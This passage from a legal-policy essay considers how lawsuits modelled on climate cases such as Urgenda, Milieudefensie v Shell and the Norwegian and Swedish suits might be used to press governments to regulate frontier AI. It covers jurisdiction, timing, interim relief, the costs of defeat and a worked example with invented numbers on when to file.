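None of these countries has a leading frontier developer, so their courts have power over foreign companies mainly because those companies want customers there. In August 2024, Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had X blocked throughout Brazil after it refused to remove accounts and closed its local office. The company complied within six weeks, naming a legal representative and paying its fines. India is a larger market, and Sam Altman has called it OpenAI's second-largest.

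Indian judges already give foreign platforms precise instructions. In August 2026 the Delhi High Court gave Meta and Google 24 hours to acknowledge complaints about deepfakes of the television journalist Rajat Sharma and another 36 hours to act on them (India TV, *Delhi HC orders Meta, YouTube to pull down deepfake videos*, 2026; Sharma chairs the channel). Such an order works because the videos are visible and the companies can delete them. A judge in Delhi could similarly ban the sale of an AI model until someone had tested it.

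But she could not inspect a laboratory in California or stop a dangerous test there. India faced this problem after 1984, when gas from an American company's pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Indian courts tried for years to bring the company's former chairman, Warren Anderson, to trial. The United States refused to extradite him, and he died in Florida in 2014.

### Would judges elsewhere listen?

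A ruling from India or Brazil could still matter abroad, because judges facing a new problem look to courts that have already dealt with it. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch judges cited an American case on small contributions to a global danger, and the Bonaire judges drew on an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. If a supreme court derived a duty to supervise AI developers from the right to life, other courts could see what such a duty requires. European governments facing similar claims could no longer argue that no court had recognised one.

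How much a ruling from India or Brazil would help claimants in Europe depends on its reasoning. A Dutch judge could borrow an argument about which AI risks are serious enough to require action, especially if it rested on evidence and international documents available in every country. She couldn't borrow Brazil's action for omission or India's power to write interim rules, because the Dutch constitution doesn't allow them. Common ground under the European Convention comes mainly from international instruments and the laws of European states, so an Indian judgment would be persuasive authority at most.

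Within Latin America, a ruling in one country would more easily influence courts in others. About twenty states accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court, which expects their judges to follow its reading of the American Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 44 of that convention, any recognised nongovernmental organisation can petition the Inter-American Commission, which sends cases to the court, without being a victim itself. An AI association would therefore avoid the hardest admissibility rule at the European Court of Human Rights, though it would still have to identify the people at risk and go through the national courts first. In a 2025 opinion on the climate, the Inter-American Court held, by four votes to three, that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends. A claimant could try to extend that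 reasoning to an engineered organism. But Inter-American cases often take a decade or more, so a national court would probably have to rule on frontier AI long before the Inter-American Court did.

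## When should a case be brought, and what would a defeat cost?

Anyone planning a suit over frontier AI can file now, with little evidence and no agreed standard, or wait for a better case while the models improve. The choice is hard because courts are slow.

| Case | Suit began | First ruling | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda | November 2013 | June 2015 | Final win, December 2019 |
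| Norway, Arctic oil | October 2016 | January 2018 | Lost at home in 2020 and in Strasbourg in October 2025 |
| Milieudefensie v. Shell | April 2019 | May 2021 | Before the Dutch Supreme Court |
| Sweden, Aurora | November 2022 | None on the merits | Supreme Court rejected the claim's form, February 2025 |
| Bonaire | January 2024 | January 2026 | Appeal ruling not before the end of 2027, according to Mondaq |

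AI moves much faster. METR measures progress by how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI systems complete half the time. That number doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end. Suppose a system can handle one-hour tasks when a foundation sues, and the final judgment comes six years later. At the seven-month rate, its successors would by then handle tasks of about 1,200 hours. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, but even at half that pace they would handle tasks of about 35 hours.

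The evidence also becomes dated during the final appeal. In *Urgenda* the Supreme Court ruled in December 2019 on facts that the lower judges had established by October 2018. The delay did little harm because the climate changes slowly. In an AI case, the same fourteen months would span two doublings. A claim that a particular model is dangerous would probably be out of date before the judges reached it, while a claim that the state has no procedure for assessing new models would be much more likely to remain current.

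### Can interim relief close the gap?

Dutch claimants can ask for a provisional order in summary proceedings (*kort geding*), which usually take weeks. But Bureau Clara Wichmann's *De Obstakels van de WAMCA voor Ideele Acties* (2024), a report by public interest litigators, notes that organisations must meet the same standing conditions there as in a full case, and that judges differ widely in how closely they check them. A judge in summary proceedings also has little time for experts, and would have good reason to refuse an order if they disagreed.

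Germany's Constitutional Court can issue interim orders too. If the complaint is neither inadmissible nor plainly unfounded from the start, the court compares the harm from refusing the order if the complaint later succeeds with the harm from granting it if the complaint later fails. The possible deaths of millions would seem to decide that comparison in the claimant's favour, but a poorly substantiated warning like the one in the CERN case would be rejected before the court made it.

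Interim relief works best when a judge can suspend something. Norwegian environmental groups obtained an injunction over three North Sea oil and gas projects, and Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, report that an interim ruling by Norway's Supreme Court and a later appeal judgment supported the groups' position. The state had already approved those projects, so a judge could suspend the approvals. A claimant who wants an interim order making a government start regulating AI is asking the judge to change the status quo before trial, which judges rarely do.

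Claimants who have already won once are in a better position, because a Dutch court can make its order enforceable during an appeal. In the Bonaire case, the state asked the appeal court to suspend the order to write climate targets into law. Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026) reports that the court refused on 24 November 2026, except for aviation and shipping, which Greenpeace had deliberately left out of its claim. The state must therefore keep working on the targets, although it may still win the appeal. An AI foundation that won at first instance could hope for an enforceable order after about two years instead of six.

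### How often such cases succeed

Setzer and Higham count at least 163 framework cases against governments filed between 2015 and 2025, 15 of them in 2025. At least 49 have reached a country's highest court. Setzer and Higham classify 18 of those outcomes (37 percent) as positive for climate action and 31 as negative. Governments lose more often when claimants challenge something narrower. Highest courts have decided 215 climate cases against governments in total, and more than half had a positive outcome.

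The 37 percent figure is too optimistic for a first AI case because it leaves out claimants who lost in a lower court and gave up, and because many of the winners could cite *Urgenda* or a later judgment. Success rates also differ widely between countries. Germany has had many climate cases in its highest courts but relatively few wins, so *Neubauer* did not make the next suit easy.

### What three defeats left behind

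A defeat can set an adverse precedent, a ruling that makes later claims of the same kind harder to win. In a clear example from Norway, Greenpeace and a youth organisation challenged licences to search for oil in the Barents Sea, relying on the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In December 2020 the Supreme Court rejected the challenge and held that judges may set aside a decision of parliament under that right only if parliament has grossly neglected its duties. Every later claimant in Norway who relies on the right has to meet that test.

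The same judgment also helped the claimants. The judges accepted that the state could wait to assess the emissions from burning the oil until a company applied to start production. When the state then approved the three North Sea projects without properly assessing those emissions, the groups sued again, and this time they won.

They had also challenged the original licences at the European Court of Human Rights. In October 2025 that court found no violation, but according to Setzer and Higham it held for the first time that Article 8 imposes procedural duties on states that approve fossil fuel production. A state's assessment of a project must be timely, open to the public and include the emissions from burning exported fuel. A claimant in an AI case could cite this ruling if her government approved or paid for a dangerous project without assessing it. The ruling would help less against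 a government that has no licensing system and so approves nothing.

In Sweden, several hundred young people, organised as Aurora, sued the state for doing too little about climate change. In February 2025 the Supreme Court held that the courts could not hear the case in that form. Judges could not order parliament or the government to take specific climate measures, and the individual claimants did not meet the strict conditions that the European Court of Human Rights had set in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The court added that an association might be able to sue if it met certain requirements. The young people lost more than two years, but later claimants in Sweden now know to sue as an association and to leave the choice of measures to the state.

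The Shell case matters most for AI because the appeal judges raised two objections that an AI claimant would also face. In 2021 the environmental group Milieudefensie won an order that Shell cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45 percent by 2030. An appeal court reversed it in November 2024. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Milieudefensie hoopt dat Hoge Raad Shell dwingt tot CO2-reductie*, the judges agreed that companies like Shell must reduce their emissions, but thought scientists did not agree closely enough on the required cut for the court to set a percentage. They also thought an order would not work because other companies could take over Shell's fuel trade. There is even less agreement on how safe an AI model must be, and a government would argue that a foreign developer could replace any company it restricted.

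Both sides argued the case before the Dutch Supreme Court on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, objected that the appeal judges considered a wide range of sources when deciding whether Shell had a duty, but only scientific consensus when deciding what the duty required. He called the two questions two sides of the same coin, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Hoogste rechter buigt zich over historische Klimaatzaak van Milieudefensie tegen Shell*, which follows Milieudefensie's own account. On the second objection, Milieudefensie cites a recent French ruling against TotalEnergies, which it says rejected a similar argument (Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*).

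The Dutch Supreme Court will probably rule in Milieudefensie v Shell in the first half of 2027. If it accepts Cox's argument, Dutch judges could specify what a duty requires without an agreed figure, and the lack of such a figure is the biggest gap in a Dutch AI claim. If it upholds the appeal judgment, the state will cite the ruling in its first written defence. The ruling would not bind judges in a Convention case against the state, because Shell is a company and Milieudefensie relies on tort law, but a Dutch foundation still has good reason to wait for it.

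Milieudefensie itself did not wait, and in April 2026 it announced a second suit, asking a court to stop Shell from developing new oil and gas fields. It argues that Shell's plans conflict with the duty of care that the appeal judges recognised when they ruled against the group, according to Metro's *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*.

### Who else pays for a defeat

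A defeat in a Dutch court could bind people who never sued. Since the 2020 reform, a ruling in a collective action binds everyone in the group the organisation represents, except those who opt out. Bureau Clara Wichmann objects that campaign groups often cannot define the people they represent narrowly or offer them a realistic way to opt out. If a foundation sued over AI on behalf of all residents and lost, the state would argue that the ruling also bound the supporters of a second foundation with better evidence.

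A German claimant risks less in this respect. When the Constitutional Court refuses to take up a complaint, it often gives no reasons, and the refusal does not settle the constitutional question. A refusal that gives reasons can still influence later cases, as the CERN decision shows.

Suits can also provoke politicians. In 2023 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a motion by Chris Stoffer, leader of the small Christian party SGP. It asked the government to examine stricter rules on whether campaign groups that sue under Article 3:305a are representative, according to a justice ministry memo (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025). The usual argument for such rules, which appears in the lower house's records (Tweede Kamer), is that groups representing very few people can bring suits with large consequences for everyone. The next coalition promised to look into the idea. In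 March 2025 Smitskam, a member of the far-right PVV, asked what the government had done about it (*Vragen van het lid Smitskam*, 2025), and that June the ministry had a comparative study of other countries' rules. Voters seem less worried. Joop's *Rechtse partijen willen kritische ngo's het liefst aan banden leggen* reports a survey in which more than 80 percent of Dutch people said civil society groups should be able to sue the state if it breaks the law.

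Even a failed suit can prompt a government to propose a law blocking similar ones. In 2025 a German appeals court rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE because the risk that a glacial lake would flood his house was too small. But the judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable. Setzer and Higham report that Bavaria responded with a bill to shield companies from such claims. New Zealand's government has announced a similar law after its Supreme Court merely allowed a climate claim to go ahead.

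Opponents sometimes sue the claimants. Greenpeace Romania faces a lawsuit after it went to court over a gas project of the state company Romgaz. A small AI safety group that challenged a government's support for a wealthy developer could not survive many such lawsuits.

### The case for filing early

In 2005 Sheila Watt-Cloutier, an Inuit leader from northern Canada, asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to hold the United States responsible for global warming. Large human rights organisations had declined to help because they thought climate change had nothing to do with human rights. The Commission dismissed her petition, but Rodríguez-Garavito recounts that it drew worldwide attention to the Inuit and to climate change, which surprised even her lawyers. An early AI suit could likewise persuade human rights lawyers to take AI seriously even if it failed, though AI already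 gets far more publicity than climate change did in 2005.

Lawsuits can also reveal information. When campaigners challenged a very large data centre in Buckinghamshire, the British government admitted that it should not have approved the site without properly considering the environmental effects. Setzer and Higham think the full scale of those effects would probably have stayed hidden without the suit.

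An early suit also creates a record of what the state knew, so ministers can't later claim that nobody warned them. But a claimant can get most of this benefit without risking a defeat. She can send the government a formal letter with the evidence, as Urgenda did a year before it sued, and request the relevant documents under freedom of information law.

### The case for waiting

*Urgenda* was brought after governments had endorsed the range of emissions cuts behind the court's 25 percent order. A foundation that sued in 2005 would have had no such range to offer the judges, and might have left behind a ruling that emissions policy belongs to politicians.

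For AI, a clear breach may appear sooner than an agreed standard. For example, a government might publish an assessment that recommends testing before release and then not act on it, or miss a deadline in its own AI law. In Germany, a new statute would also start the one-year limit for complaints, so a claimant there can't always choose when to file. If the danger is real, waiting also risks a catastrophe before the case is filed, when it would be too late to protect anyone from it.

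### An invented calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foundation thinks a suit has a 5 percent chance of success if filed now and a 25 percent chance if filed in two years. If it files now and loses, it can try again in two years, but the defeat will have halved its later chance to 12.5 percent.

Let a late win be worth 1 and an early win be worth *E*. Waiting is then worth 0.25. Filing now is worth 0.05 × *E* for the chance of an early win, plus 0.95 × 0.125, or about 0.119, for the chance of losing first and winning later. The two options are equal when 0.05 × *E* is about 0.131, so filing now is better only if an early win is worth more than about 2.6 times as much as a late one.

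The result depends heavily on how much damage the defeat does. The table changes only that number.

| Later chance after an early defeat | How much an early win must be worth, compared with a late one |
|---|---|
| 12.5 percent (halved) | 2.6 times |
| 20 percent (cut by a fifth) | 1.2 times |
| 25 percent (no damage) | 0.25 times |

The Norwegian and Dutch claimants used parts of their defeats in new suits, so the outcome in the second row is plausible for a carefully limited claim. Asking a court to order "adequate regulation" would risk an outcome closer to the first row, because the court could refuse with a general statement that AI policy is for parliament.

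Whether an early win would be worth 2.6 times as much depends on what the court would order. An order to publish a risk assessment in 2028 instead of 2030 is probably not worth that much unless the government acts on the findings. An order imposing a binding safeguard could be, if the safeguard took effect before the release of a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

The calculation also assumes that the first suit ends within two years, which is realistic only for a ruling at first instance. A foundation that loses there can limit the damage by not appealing, because a district court's judgment carries much less weight than a supreme court's. But the foundation cannot stop someone else from filing a weaker case and appealing it to the supreme court.
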